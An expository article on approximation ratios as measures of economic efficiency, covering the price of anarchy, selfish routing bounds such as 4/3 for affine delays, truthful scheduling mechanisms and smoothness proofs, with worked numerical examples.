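# Approximation ratios as measures of economic efficiency

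## What is an approximation ratio, and how did it become a measure of economic efficiency?

An approximation ratio is the fraction of a reference quantity, usually the best achievable value, that a procedure is guaranteed to achieve in every case of a stated class. Computer scientists first used such ratios to judge fast algorithms for problems that nobody knows how to solve exactly in a reasonable time. Since 1999, they and a fair number of economists have used the same kind of guarantee to bound how much welfare is lost because people act in their own interest, keep what they know private, or face an allocation problem too hard to solve. The reference quantity is called the benchmark, and the meaning of a ratio depends heavily on which benchmark is used.

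### A rule that always secures half

A manager has two workers, A and B, and two jobs, and each worker can do one job. The table gives the value each worker would produce in each job.

| | Job 1 | Job 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Worker A | 10 | 11 |
| Worker B | 0 | 10 |

A quick rule is to take the largest number in the table, commit to that pair, strike out its row and column, and go on with what remains. Computer scientists call this a greedy algorithm, since it grabs the largest immediate gain and never goes back on a choice. Here it sends A to job 2 for 11 and leaves B with job 1, worth 0, for a total of 11. Sending A to job 1 and B to job 2 would have produced 20, so the greedy rule secures 55 per cent of the optimum. (Anyone can see the better assignment in a table this small, and fast exact methods exist for assignment problems of any size. The attraction of the greedy rule is that its analysis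 is short and that similar reasoning works where nobody knows a fast exact method.)

With a thousand workers, a thousand jobs and any non-negative values, the greedy rule still achieves at least half the optimal total. Each pair in an optimal assignment was either chosen by the greedy rule or ruled out when the rule chose another pair with the same worker or job. Both pairs were available at that step, so the chosen pair was worth at least as much. We can link each optimal pair to the greedy pair that ruled it out, or to itself if the greedy rule chose it. A greedy pair contains one worker and one job, and the optimal assignment uses each worker and each job once, so at most two optimal pairs are linked to each greedy pair, and neither is worth more than that greedy pair. The optimal total is therefore at most twice the greedy total. In the table, the greedy pair worth 11 ruled out both optimal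 pairs, worth 10 each, and their total of 20 is less than twice 11.

The argument puts an upper bound on the optimum without finding it, using only the fact that in every assignment nobody does two jobs and no job goes to two people. This is a large part of the method's appeal, because in most applications computing the optimum would take too long or require information that people keep private.

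For a table I, write ALG(I) for the greedy total and OPT(I) for the optimum. The approximation ratio of the rule is the smallest value of ALG(I)/OPT(I) over all tables in the class (strictly the infimum, since no single table need attain it). The definition does not average over tables or assume which ones are likely, so one bad table can determine the ratio. The example shows that the ratio is at most 0.55, and the proof shows that it is at least 0.5. Changing the 11 to 10.01 lowers the upper bound to 0.5005, since the greedy rule then gets 10.01 out of 20. A bound is tight when examples attain or approach it in this way, and no proof can then improve it for that rule and class. A narrower class can still have a better ratio. If every value in the table lies between 10 and 11, any complete assignment achieves at least 10/11 of the optimum.

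### Two ways of writing the number

For costs, the ratio is usually the cost incurred divided by the lowest possible cost, so it is at least 1. For benefits, it is the benefit achieved divided by the highest possible benefit, so it is at most 1. Roughgarden and Tardos (2007), in *Introduction to the Inefficiency of Equilibria*, define the ratio for both cases, and in both a value near 1 means near-optimal. Many papers, however, invert the benefit ratio and would call the greedy rule a "2-approximation". Hartline (2026), in *Robustness in Mechanism Design*, converts such results back to fractions between 0 and 1 and calls the choice a matter of convention.

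Whether a ratio is written as 2 or as one half is only a convention as long as the quantity stays the same. A cost ratio of 2 and a benefit ratio of one half are different findings, because a ratio depends on where zero is set. For example, a traveller who needs 40 minutes for a trip that could take 20 has a cost ratio of 2. If arriving is worth 100 minutes to her, she keeps a net benefit of 60 minutes out of a possible 80, which is a benefit ratio of three quarters.

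### Judging behaviour instead of an algorithm

In economic uses, the benchmark stays in the denominator, and the numerator is the value of the outcome that people's own choices produce. The most common objective is social welfare, the sum of all participants' values, in which payments cancel out. Suppose a seller who values a bicycle at 4 sells it for 6 to a buyer who values it at 10. The buyer gets a surplus of 4 and the seller gets 6 in cash, for a total of 10. At a price of 9, the buyer gets 1 and the seller gets 9, so the total is still 10.

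The first best is the outcome that would have the highest welfare if everyone's information were public and everyone did as told. If a buyer values a car at 10 and the seller values it at 9, the first best is a sale. The second best is the highest welfare that any mechanism (a set of rules for reporting, allocating and paying) can achieve when participants act on their own incentives, may walk away, and receive no outside subsidy. Under these constraints, the sale may not happen, because each side would misstate its value to get a better price. Hartline generally measures against the second best, so that the ratio reflects what a designer loses by not knowing the distribution of values and excludes the loss that incentives would cause anyway.

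The numerator is usually the total cost at a Nash equilibrium, a choice of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. In Roughgarden and Tardos's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player bears a cost of 4 in the only equilibrium, but they could bear 2 each by coordinating. The total cost is 8 when 4 was possible, so the ratio is 2.

A Bayes–Nash equilibrium applies the same idea to players who know their own values but only the distribution of the others'. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays her own bid, suppose there are two bidders whose values are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. It is an equilibrium for each to bid half her value, and the bidder with the higher value wins. If one bidder's range is 0 to 2 instead, the equilibrium becomes complicated, and as Hartline illustrates, the item sometimes goes to the bidder who values it less.

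A coarse correlated equilibrium is looser still. It is a joint distribution of play, possibly with a shared signal, in which no player gains by committing beforehand to one fixed strategy. For example, two drivers who obey a traffic light at a crossing are in a coarse correlated equilibrium. A driver who decided in advance always to go would crash half the time, and one who decided always to wait would never cross, even on green. The lecture notes *Algorithmic Game Theory* (2018) explain that every Nash equilibrium is also a coarse correlated equilibrium, but the reverse is not true. A guarantee that holds for all coarse correlated equilibria is therefore stronger than one that holds only for Nash equilibria.

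Games often have several equilibria. The price of anarchy is the ratio between the worst equilibrium and the optimum, and the price of stability is the same ratio for the best equilibrium. Roughgarden and Tardos give an example in which the two are nearly as far apart as possible. In it, 100 players each need a connection between the same two points. They can use a link that costs 100 in total or one that costs 1.01, and the users of a link split its cost equally. If all of them use the expensive link, each pays 1, and anyone who moved alone to the cheap link would pay 1.01, so everybody stays and the total cost is 100. It is also an equilibrium for everybody to share the cheap link, and this is optimal. The price of anarchy is therefore about 99, and the price of stability is 1.

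Even the best equilibrium can cost much more than the optimum. In a second network from the same chapter, 100 players can share a route that costs 1.01 in total, but player number i also has a private link that costs 1/i. Player 100 leaves first, since the private link costs 0.01 and an equal share of the route costs slightly more. With 99 left to share, player 99 leaves for the same reason, and so on down to player 1. The only equilibrium costs 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100, roughly 5.2, compared with 1.01 if everyone shared the route, so the price of stability is above 5.

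No bound covers all games, because raising the equilibrium costs in the Prisoner's Dilemma raises the ratio without limit. The theorems therefore concern classes of games, and a bound for a class takes the worst case over both the games in the class and the equilibria of each game. For road networks of any size whose delays rise linearly with traffic, the bound is 4/3. For welfare, the corresponding number is the welfare guarantee, the fraction of optimal welfare that every equilibrium reaches.

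### What economists measured before 1999

Economists had used a ratio to measure inefficiency long before this. In *The Coefficient of Resource Utilization*, Debreu (1951) looked for a numerical value of the "dead loss" in an economy that falls short of the optimum. His coefficient is the share of its resources that a society would need, if it used them perfectly, to leave everyone as well off as they are now. A coefficient of 0.9 would mean that a tenth of the resources goes to waste.

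A simpler measure caught on. When a monopolist charges more than cost, some people who would have paid more than cost don't buy. The lost gain is the full markup on the first lost sale and falls to zero on the last, so on a supply-and-demand diagram the total loss is a triangle, with the markup as its height and the lost sales as its base. The French engineer Jules Dupuit described such triangles in 1844, but economists very rarely estimated the losses until Arnold Harberger did, according to *Three Sides of Harberger Triangles* (Hines, 1999).

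Harberger (2009), *Monopoly and Resource Allocation*, is a reprint of a 1954 article that used the profit rates of 73 American manufacturing industries in 1924–28. Harberger read above-average profits as a sign that prices were too high, assumed constant costs and a demand elasticity of one, and added up the triangles. The total was 59 million dollars, less than a tenth of one per cent of national income. It is so small partly because moderate overpricing produces small triangles. At that elasticity, a price 10 per cent too high cuts sales by about 10 per cent, so the loss is half of 10 per cent of 10 per cent, or half a per cent of the industry's sales. Corrections to the data raised the total slightly, and Harberger attributed no more than a thirteenth of one per cent of national income to monopoly itself.

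This estimate covers one economy over five years and depends heavily on its assumptions. Economists using other methods have since found larger costs, as in the Minneapolis Fed's *New and Larger Costs of Monopoly and Tariffs*. An approximation ratio, by contrast, needs no data and holds for every member of its class, including cases that never arise in practice, so it may greatly overstate the inefficiency of any particular one.

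Theorists had results on how quickly markets approach full efficiency as they grow. Aldo Rustichini, Mark Satterthwaite and Steven Williams proved in 1994 that in a market with m buyers and m sellers, the share of the possible gains that is lost is of order 1/m². This is reassuring for a stock exchange but less helpful for a market with three traders on each side, because the constant in front of 1/m² depends on how the traders' values are distributed.

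### The two papers of 1999

In *Worst-case equilibria*, Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou (1999) proposed the ratio between the worst Nash equilibrium and the social optimum as a measure of how well a system works when its users share a resource without cooperating. They called it the coordination ratio, and Papadimitriou introduced the name "price of anarchy" two years later. Earlier studies had compared the optimum with the best equilibrium, but Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou objected that this measures what implicit coordination could achieve. They wanted to measure the loss from having no coordination.

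In their deliberately simple model, several users each send some traffic over one of m identical parallel links. A user's delay is the total load on the chosen link, and the cost to the system is the expected load on the busiest link. With two links and two users who each send one unit, the optimum is one user per link, with a cost of 1. Another equilibrium is for each user to choose a link by tossing a coin. Half the time they choose the same link, which then has a load of 2, so the expected cost is 3/2. The journal version by Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou (2009) contains the proof that, with two identical links and any number of users, the expected cost at equilibrium is at most 3/2 times the optimum.

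Finding the optimum in this model is NP-complete, so no fast method is known for all cases. As with the greedy assignment, the proof avoids computing the optimum by using two facts: the busiest link must carry at least half of all the traffic, and at least the largest single load. If each user's traffic is on the busiest link with probability at most 3/4, the expected load there is at most 3/4 of all traffic, which is at most 3/2 of the optimum. The remaining case is harder, but using the equilibrium condition to limit how often users collide gives the same bound. With m links, the ratio grows without limit as m increases, but very slowly, in proportion to log m / log log m.

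The other paper came from mechanism design, the branch of economics that looks for rules under which self-interested people reveal what they know. Nisan and Ronen (2001), in *Algorithmic Mechanism Design*, the journal version of a 1999 conference paper, studied how to divide tasks among m machines with different owners. Only a machine's owner knows how long it needs for each task, and the designer wants the last machine to finish as early as possible. Their mechanism gives each task to the machine that reports the shortest time for it and pays the owner an amount equal to the second-shortest reported time. An owner's report affects whether the machine gets the task but not the price, so reporting the truth is always a best choice. A mechanism with this property is called truthful.

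The mechanism's approximation ratio is m, the number of machines. Its finishing time cannot exceed the total work, which it minimizes, and even an optimal schedule must put at least 1/m of that minimum on some machine. The mechanism therefore takes at most m times as long as the optimal schedule. This bound is tight. If one machine needs 60 minutes for each of ten tasks and nine others need 61, the mechanism gives all ten tasks to the first machine and finishes after ten hours, while giving each machine one task would take 61 minutes. Nisan and Ronen conjectured that no deterministic truthful mechanism has a ratio below m. Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Kovács (2023) proved this more than two decades later in *A proof of the Nisan-Ronen conjecture*.

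Neither paper was about social welfare, which is a little odd given what came later. Both measured the heaviest load, an engineer's objective. An economist would call the Nisan–Ronen mechanism perfectly efficient, because it minimises the sum of the owners' costs. Its second-price payments make it one of the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanisms, which economists had known since the 1970s and which always achieve the highest total value if someone can compute it. To find a loss caused by truthfulness alone, Nisan and Ronen needed an objective that these mechanisms do not optimise.

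The two papers brought into economics theorems that give a single number that holds for every situation in a class. Economists had already measured losses and used ratios, but theory had mostly proved that an outcome is efficient or that it is not, and empirical work had measured losses in one economy at a time. The new theorems treat efficiency as a matter of degree, which Gonczarowski and Segev (2026), in *Quantifying Inefficiency*, describe as a continuum in place of a yes or no. They credit theoretical computer science with the abundant use of such theorems and the techniques for proving them, though they also list examples by economists, including McAfee, Rogerson and Neeman in 2002 and 2003.

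Allowing for some loss also lets economists analyse more situations. Roughgarden, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2017) point out in *The Price of Anarchy in Auctions* that the traditional search for exact and optimal solutions limits the analysis to rather stylised settings. A ratio also stays the same when all values are multiplied by a thousand. Hartline gives this as the main reason to prefer it to an absolute loss when a mechanism has to serve both small and large markets.

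### Three sources of loss

Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou explicitly added a new source of loss to two that computer scientists already studied. Approximation algorithms lose value because computing power is limited, and online algorithms because they must act before the whole input has arrived. The new loss came from a lack of coordination among self-interested users, who in this model know everything and have no computational limits. Mechanism design then introduced a different kind of hidden information from the online kind, because the facts already exist but the people who hold them will report them only if doing so benefits them.

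Scheduling is useful for comparing the three economic sources of inefficiency (self-interest, hidden information and limited computation) because researchers have worked out a ratio for each.

- Self-interest: when the owners of the jobs choose among m identical machines, the worst equilibrium is off by a factor of order log m / log log m.
- Hidden information: when the owners of the machines must have a reason to tell the truth, the factor is m for deterministic mechanisms. Tossing coins roughly halves it. Wang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Tight Analysis of Randomized Truthful Scheduling*, proved that no mechanism that is truthful on average gets below (m+1)/2, and an earlier mechanism achieves (m+5)/2. Unlimited computing power would not help with either figure.
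- Limited computation: when everyone is honest and obedient but the scheduler must be fast, Nisan and Ronen cite a known algorithm with factor 2 and a proof that getting below 3/2 is NP-hard.

With ten machines, requiring truthfulness can thus lead to an approximation ratio of 10, while requiring a fast algorithm leads to a ratio of at most 2. The ratio for self-interest is harder to compare with these because it assumes identical machines and treats the jobs as the players.

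The sources also interact. Incentive constraints can make a hard problem even harder to approximate, which Roughgarden (2011), in *Approximation in Algorithmic Game Theory*, lists among the reasons why full optimality is so often out of reach. In the greedy rule's case, suppose the numbers in the table are the workers' own values for the jobs, and the manager adds Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payments, which give each worker the other's reported value for the job the other receives, minus an amount the worker cannot influence. If A is honest, the rule gives her job 2, and her payoff before subtracting that amount is 11 from her own job plus 0 from B's. If she reports only 9 for job 2, the rule finds the optimal assignment, and her payoff rises to 10 plus 10. She would have no reason to lie if the manager used an exact algorithm instead.

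## How much travel time is lost when drivers choose their own routes?

The bound of 4/3 for road networks with linear delays means that drivers who each pick their own fastest route spend at most a third more total time on the road than they would under the best possible assignment of routes. Some networks with only two roads reach this limit.

### Pigou's two roads

The economist Arthur Pigou described the situation in 1920, and Roughgarden (2007), in *Selfish Routing and the Price of Anarchy*, gives the version that is now standard. Many drivers have to get from one town to another by one of two roads. The wide road takes one hour however many people use it. The narrow road takes x hours when a share x of the drivers use it, so it is faster than the wide road unless everybody uses it, in which case both take an hour. In equilibrium everybody therefore takes the narrow road, and every trip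 takes an hour.

Suppose a dispatcher sends half the drivers down each road. Those on the wide road still need an hour, those on the narrow road need half an hour, and the average is 3/4 of an hour. No other split is better, because the average with a share x on the narrow road is x·x + (1 − x)·1, which is lowest at x = 1/2. The price of anarchy in this network is 1 divided by 3/4, or 4/3.

Compared with equilibrium, the dispatcher saves half the drivers 30 minutes and makes nobody worse off. Without the dispatcher, the even split would not last, because anyone on the wide road could save almost half an hour by switching. A driver who switches counts the x hours she will spend on the narrow road but ignores how much she delays the others there. She delays each of them only slightly, but the delays add up to another x hours. One more driver on the narrow road therefore adds 2x hours to total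 travel time. Once more than half the drivers use that road, this exceeds the one hour a driver adds by taking the wide road. A toll on the narrow road that drivers dislike as much as half an hour of driving would make them split evenly without a dispatcher.

### A new road that slows everybody down

In Pigou's example, drivers fail to make good use of the existing roads. Dietrich Braess showed in 1968 that adding a road can make every driver slower (translated into English as *On a Paradox of Traffic Planning*, Braess, Nagurney and Wakolbinger 2005). *How Bad is Selfish Routing?* (Roughgarden and Tardos 2001) uses a simplified version of his example with two routes from start to destination. The northern route begins with a narrow road, which takes x hours as before, and continues on a wide road, which takes an hour. The southern route has the wide road first. Drivers split evenly, so each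 trip takes 1/2 + 1 = 3/2 hours.

The city then builds a link from the midpoint of the northern route to the midpoint of the southern one, and crossing it takes no time. A driver can now use both narrow roads and avoid both wide ones. Since a narrow road never takes more than an hour, this new route is never slower than either of the old ones, so everybody takes it. Both narrow roads fill up, and each trip takes two hours. A driver who switched back to an old route would still take two hours, one on a full narrow road and one on a wide road. The best assignment doesn't use the new link and still takes 3/2 hours, so the ratio is again 4/3.

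### Why the loss is at most a third

Both examples use a model that transport researchers have used since the 1950s. Fixed amounts of traffic travel between any number of pairs of places, and each driver is a negligible part of the total, so traffic can split among routes in any proportion. Each road has a delay function c, where c(x) is the road's travel time when it carries an amount x of traffic. The function is continuous, never negative and never decreasing. In equilibrium, no route in use is slower than any other route between the same two places. Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten proved in 1956 that such an equilibrium always exists and that all equilibria of a network have the same total travel time. The price of anarchy and the price of stability are therefore equal in this model.

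Roughgarden and Tardos proved that if every delay function is affine, of the form ax + b with a and b at least 0, total travel time in equilibrium is at most 4/3 of the minimum. (If drivers are few enough for each to affect traffic noticeably, the bound rises to 5/2.) Their proof builds up the optimal traffic in two halves and bounds the travel time each half adds. *A Geometric Approach to the Price of Anarchy in Nonatomic Congestion Games*, by Correa, Schulz and Stier-Moses, later gave a shorter proof that can be shown in a single picture.

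Write f for the equilibrium traffic on a road and g for the traffic on the same road under some other assignment of the same trips, for instance the optimal one. Imagine freezing the travel time on every road at its equilibrium value c(f). All drivers are already on a fastest route at these frozen times, so reassigning them cannot lower the total. Summing over all roads,

total of c(f)·f ≤ total of c(f)·g.

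Mathematicians call this condition a variational inequality. The left side is the true cost of the equilibrium. The right side is not the true cost of the other assignment, because under that assignment a road would take c(g) and not c(f). To correct for this, split each term on the right into two parts:

c(f)·g = c(g)·g + (c(f) − c(g))·g.

The first parts add up to the true total travel time of the other assignment. The second part is the error from freezing the travel times. It is positive only on roads that have less traffic under the other assignment, so the remaining roads cannot weaken the bound.

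A graph with traffic on the horizontal axis and travel time on the vertical axis shows how large the error can be. The road's delay function is a straight line on this graph. The road's equilibrium cost c(f)·f is the area of a rectangle with width f and height c(f). The error is the area of a smaller rectangle in its upper left corner, with width g and height c(f) − c(g). The lower right corner of the small rectangle lies on the delay line, so the small rectangle fits inside the triangle between the line and the top of the large rectangle. A rectangle in the right-angled corner of a triangle covers at most half of the triangle, and this triangle covers at most half of the large rectangle. The error is therefore at most a quarter of c(f)·f.

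Summed over all roads, the total travel time at equilibrium is at most the total for the other assignment plus a quarter of the equilibrium total. Three quarters of the equilibrium total is therefore at most the total for any assignment, including the optimal one, so the equilibrium total is at most 4/3 of the optimal total. In Pigou's network every step holds with equality, because on the narrow road f is 1 and g is 1/2, which gives the small rectangle an area of 1/4, and on the wide road freezing the travel time causes no error.

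The picture also shows why the loss is smaller when congestion accounts for only part of the travel time. The triangle starts at height b, the road's travel time when empty. If b is at least half the equilibrium travel time on every road, the triangle is at most half as tall, the error is at most an eighth, and the bound falls to 8/7.

Even Pigou's network reaches the worst case at only one level of traffic. With half as many drivers, both the equilibrium and the optimum put everyone on the narrow road, and no travel time is lost. With twice as many, the equilibrium total is 2 and the optimal total is 1.75, a ratio of 8/7. The ratio peaks at the level of traffic above which some drivers would take the wide road. In *Regularity of the Price of Anarchy in Routing Games*, Wang, Shao and Wu (2026) prove more generally that, for affine delays, the ratio over any range of demand in which the sets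 of used routes stay the same is highest at the edge of the range. This result does not extend to steeper delays. In *An Exact Counterexample to Affine-Like Price-of-Anarchy Shape in Quartic BPR Routing*, D'Ambrosio (2026) constructs a small network whose delays rise with the fourth power of traffic. Drivers use all three of its routes at every level of demand from 17 to 24, and the ratio has a peak inside that range.

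### Steeper delays

The proof uses the straight-line form of the delay functions only to show that the small rectangle covers at most a quarter of the big one. For another class of delay functions, let β be the largest share that the small rectangle can cover. The same argument then gives a price of anarchy of at most 1/(1 − β). For delay functions that flatten out as traffic grows, β is still 1/4, so the 4/3 bound also holds.

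Suppose the delay is x^p, and set f = 1. The small rectangle has the area g(1 − g^p), which is largest when g = (p+1)^(−1/p). Substituting this gives β = p(p+1)^(−(p+1)/p), and the price of anarchy is

1 / (1 − p(p+1)^(−(p+1)/p)).

Roughgarden (2002) proved in *The Price of Anarchy is Independent of the Network Topology* that the formula covers all polynomials of degree at most p with nonnegative coefficients. A road with several terms in its delay function is equivalent to a chain of roads with one term each, and the term with the highest power allows the greatest loss. Pigou's network attains the bound if the narrow road takes x^p hours.

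| Degree p | Share on the narrow road in the optimum | Average hours in the optimum | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.750 | 1.333 |
| 2 | 58% | 0.615 | 1.626 |
| 3 | 63% | 0.528 | 1.896 |
| 4 | 67% | 0.465 | 2.151 |

The last row matters most in practice, because transport planners usually model roads with polynomials of degree 4, as the US Bureau of Public Roads recommended. More than half of all travel time can be lost only if some roads take almost no time when empty. If congestion at most doubles the travel time on every road, Correa and colleagues' refined bound is 1.365, and the losses that researchers have measured on real roads tend to be smaller.

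As p grows, the average travel time in Pigou's network stays at one hour at equilibrium, while the optimal average keeps falling. At p = 100, moving 5 per cent of the drivers to the wide road cuts the time on the narrow road from an hour to well under a minute. The average falls to about 0.056 hours, almost all of it from the drivers on the wide road. For large p, the best share of drivers to divert is roughly (ln p)/p. The optimal average shrinks at the same rate, so the price of anarchy grows in proportion to p/ln p, and no finite bound covers all delay functions.

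Queueing delay on a data link with capacity u and traffic x is often modelled as 1/(u − x), which rises steeply as traffic approaches capacity. Roughgarden calculated that if total traffic is at most R and every link has a capacity of at least u, with R below u, the price of anarchy is ½(1 + √(u/(u − R))). This is 1.5 when R is 75 per cent of u, and 5.5 when R is 99 per cent of u. Some spare capacity on every link therefore keeps the possible loss moderate.

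### Why the shape of the network does not matter

Large networks can be no worse than two parallel roads, even when drivers on different trips slow each other down. The proof depends on the network only through the variational inequality, which holds for every network, and the rest compares two rectangles on one road at a time. The road with the largest β therefore determines the bound, and a two-road network attains it when that road is the narrow one and the wide one has constant travel time. Roughgarden proved this first, by a different argument and under mild conditions on the delay functions.

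The constant travel time is essential to the example. Roughgarden and Tardos show that if the delay on every road is proportional to traffic, with no fixed part, the equilibrium is optimal in every network. An extra driver on any road then adds exactly twice her own delay to the total travel time, so the fastest route for her is also the one that adds the least to the total.

The network's shape does affect how much damage a badly placed road can do. With affine delays, closing roads can never cut travel time by more than a quarter, because any traffic pattern on the remaining roads was also possible before. With arbitrary delays, Roughgarden constructs networks with n junctions (n even) in which closing n/2 − 1 roads makes everybody's trip n/2 times as fast. Finding the best roads to close is hard, even with affine delays. In that case, closing nothing guarantees a travel time within a factor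 of 4/3 of what the best closures would achieve, and no fast algorithm can guarantee a smaller factor unless P = NP.

The network's shape also affects how much time drivers could save by accepting slightly slower routes. *How Much Can Approximate Equilibria Change the Social Cost of Selfish Routing?* (Cheng and Jiang, 2026) considers ten copies of Pigou's network in a row. In equilibrium, everyone takes all ten narrow roads and needs ten hours. If a navigation app sends each tenth of the drivers onto the wide road in a different copy, each narrow road takes 0.9 hours and every trip takes 9.1 hours. A driver who ignored the app and stayed on the narrow roads would need 9 hours, so by accepting a route about 1 per cent slower than the fastest, all drivers save 9 per cent of the equilibrium time. In a single copy of the network, the same tolerance saves only about 1 per cent.

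### Comparing with twice the traffic

The ratio has no upper limit for arbitrary delays, but Roughgarden and Tardos found another guarantee that holds however steeply delays rise with traffic. In every network, the total travel time in equilibrium is at most the lowest total possible when twice as much traffic is routed through the same network.

The proof is easy if all roads run side by side between the same two towns. If the amount of traffic is r and every trip takes time L in equilibrium, the total travel time is r·L. When 2r travels on the same roads, however it is divided, the roads that carry less than in equilibrium carry at most r between them, because all the roads together carried only r in equilibrium. The other roads therefore carry at least r. Each of them is at least as full as in equilibrium, so a trip on it takes at least L, and the total is at least r·L.

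In a general network, routes share roads, so this sorting no longer works. Roughgarden and Tardos instead pretend that no road is ever faster than in equilibrium, even when it is empty. Every route then takes at least L, the equilibrium travel time, so the total travel time for 2r units of traffic is at least 2r·L. This overstates the total on each road by at most c(f)·f, the road's total travel time in equilibrium. Across the network, these overstatements add up to at most r·L, so the true total for 2r units is at least r·L.

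The same reasoning gives a weaker bound for smaller increases in traffic. Total travel time at equilibrium is at most ten times that of the optimal routing of 10 per cent more traffic. For affine delays, Correa and colleagues prove that the optimal routing of 25 per cent more traffic takes at least as much total time as the equilibrium. A smaller percentage would not be enough in Pigou's network, where the optimal total for 1.25 units of traffic is exactly 1, the same as the equilibrium total for one unit.

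The theorem compares an equilibrium with an optimum that has to carry more traffic, but *Resource Augmentation* (Roughgarden, 2020) turns it into a comparison at equal traffic. Every delay function c(x) is replaced by c(x/2)/2, so a road with traffic x takes half as long as the old road took with traffic x/2. Selfish drivers on these faster roads do at least as well as optimally routed drivers on the old ones. For the queueing delay 1/(u − x), the replacement is 1/(2u − x), which is the delay on a link with twice the capacity. Instead of controlling routes, a network operator can therefore work out what capacity each link would need under optimal routing and build twice as much.

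Doubling the lanes of ordinary roads is not enough, because it changes c(x) to c(x/2) without halving the travel time on an empty road. Suppose two units of traffic use Pigou's roads. In equilibrium, one unit takes each road, every trip takes an hour, and the total travel time is 2. The optimal total is 1.75. If the city doubles the lanes on both roads, all drivers take the narrow road, every trip still takes an hour, and the total remains 2.

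The theorem also gives a bound on the loss in a particular network without computing the optimum. Applied to half the current traffic, it implies that the optimal total travel time for today's traffic is at least the equilibrium total for half of it. The price of anarchy is therefore at most the factor by which the equilibrium total grows when traffic doubles from half its present level. If that total triples, for example, travel time under selfish routing is at most three times the optimum. The bound is often loose (in Pigou's network it is 4, while the true ratio is 4/3), but it shows that selfish routing can be disastrous only where travel times are extremely sensitive to the amount of traffic.

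## How can one inequality bound the loss in many different games?

The proof of the 4/3 bound uses the equilibrium condition only once, and the rest would hold for any traffic pattern. According to *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018), researchers also proved price-of-anarchy bounds for facility location, scheduling and auctions between 1999 and 2008, and by the end of that decade it was clear that many of the proofs had the same structure. *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy* (Roughgarden 2015, the journal version of a 2009 conference paper) turned this structure into a general condition called smoothness.

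### The inequality and the bound

Take a game in which each player i picks a strategy and bears a cost Cᵢ(s), which depends on the whole list s of strategies. Let C(s) be the sum of these costs, and let s∗ be some other outcome, for instance the optimal one. Now imagine that player i alone switches to her strategy in s∗ while the others keep their strategies in s. Her cost is then Cᵢ(s∗ᵢ, s₋ᵢ), where s₋ᵢ stands for the others' strategies. Do this for each player separately and add up the results. The game is (λ, μ)-smooth, for some λ > 0 and μ < 1, if every two outcomes s and s∗ satisfy

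sum of Cᵢ(s∗ᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≤ λ·C(s∗) + μ·C(s).

If s is a Nash equilibrium and s∗ is optimal, three lines lead to a bound:

| Line | Reason |
|---|---|
| C(s) = sum of Cᵢ(s) | Definition of total cost |
| ≤ sum of Cᵢ(s∗ᵢ, s₋ᵢ) | Equilibrium: no player gains by switching alone |
| ≤ λ·C(s∗) + μ·C(s) | Smoothness |

Subtracting μ·C(s) and dividing by 1 − μ gives C(s) ≤ λ/(1 − μ) · C(s∗), so the price of anarchy is at most λ/(1 − μ).

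An example from a 2011 talk by Roughgarden has two drivers and a network like Braess's. The northern route starts with a road that takes 2 minutes per driver on it, followed by one that always takes 12. The southern route starts with a road that always takes 5 minutes, followed by one that takes 5 per driver. A link that takes no time lets drivers go from the first northern road to the second southern road. In equilibrium both drivers use this link, and each takes 4 + 10 = 14 minutes, for a total of 28. In the optimum one driver goes north and the other south, for a total of 14 + 10 = 24 minutes. If one driver alone switched from the equilibrium, the northern route would take that driver 16 minutes and the southern route 15. The sum in the second line is therefore 31, which is at least the equilibrium total of 28.

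The smoothness inequality has to hold for every outcome s, including those nobody would ever play, although the three-line proof uses it only at equilibria. Because the inequality holds for every outcome, the proof still works if we average its lines over a random s. The bound therefore also holds for coarse correlated equilibria and, in the long run, for players who learn from experience.

The road networks in which each driver has a negligible effect on traffic fit the pattern with λ = 1 and μ = 1/4. This value of μ is the largest share of the big rectangle that the small one can cover.

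### Why a few large players can do more damage

In a congestion game, each player chooses among several bundles of resources, such as the roads that make up a route, and each resource has a cost c(x) per user that depends on the number x of users. Suppose again that c(x) = ax + b with a and b at least 0. Take a resource with z users in s and y users in s∗. In the imagined switches, each of the y players switches alone while the others stay in s, so she finds at most z + 1 users at the resource, including herself. The resource therefore adds at most y·(a(z + 1) + b) to the sum.

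Christodoulou and Koutsoupias noticed in 2005 that all non-negative integers y and z satisfy

y(z + 1) ≤ (5/3)y² + (1/3)z².

Multiplying by 3 and moving everything to one side turns this inequality into z² − 3yz + 5y² − 3y ≥ 0. For y = 0, the left side is z². For y = 1, it is (z − 1)(z − 2), which is negative only between 1 and 2, where there are no integers. For y ≥ 2, it equals (z − 3y/2)² + y(11y/4 − 3), and both terms are at least 0.

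Multiplying the inequality by a bounds the part of the cost that grows with use. The fixed part satisfies the same bound because b·y is at most (5/3)b·y. Adding the two parts, each resource contributes at most 5/3 of its total cost in s∗ plus 1/3 of its total cost in s. Summing over resources shows that the game is (5/3, 1/3)-smooth, so the price of anarchy is at most (5/3)/(2/3) = 5/2. The bound is higher than 4/3 because of the "+ 1". A negligible driver who switches to a road leaves it as full as it was before, but a large player makes it noticeably worse for herself, so she has less reason to leave a bad equilibrium. In the example with two drivers, the sum is 31, while smoothness only guarantees that it is at most 49⅓, and the true ratio is 28/24, or 7/6.

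Three laboratories are enough to attain 5/2. Each owns a scanner and a server, and a machine with x users takes x hours for each of them. A laboratory can do its work on its own two machines or on three machines elsewhere:

- A can use B's scanner and the servers of B and C.
- B can use C's scanner and the servers of C and A.
- C can use A's scanner and the servers of A and B.

If all three stay at home, each needs 2 hours. If all three go elsewhere, every scanner has one user and every server has two, so each laboratory needs 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 hours. If A alone came home, its scanner would have two users and its server three, which also makes 5 hours. Going elsewhere is therefore an equilibrium, and it costs 5/2 times the optimum. (Roughgarden presents this game, due to Christodoulou and Koutsoupias, in abstract form.)

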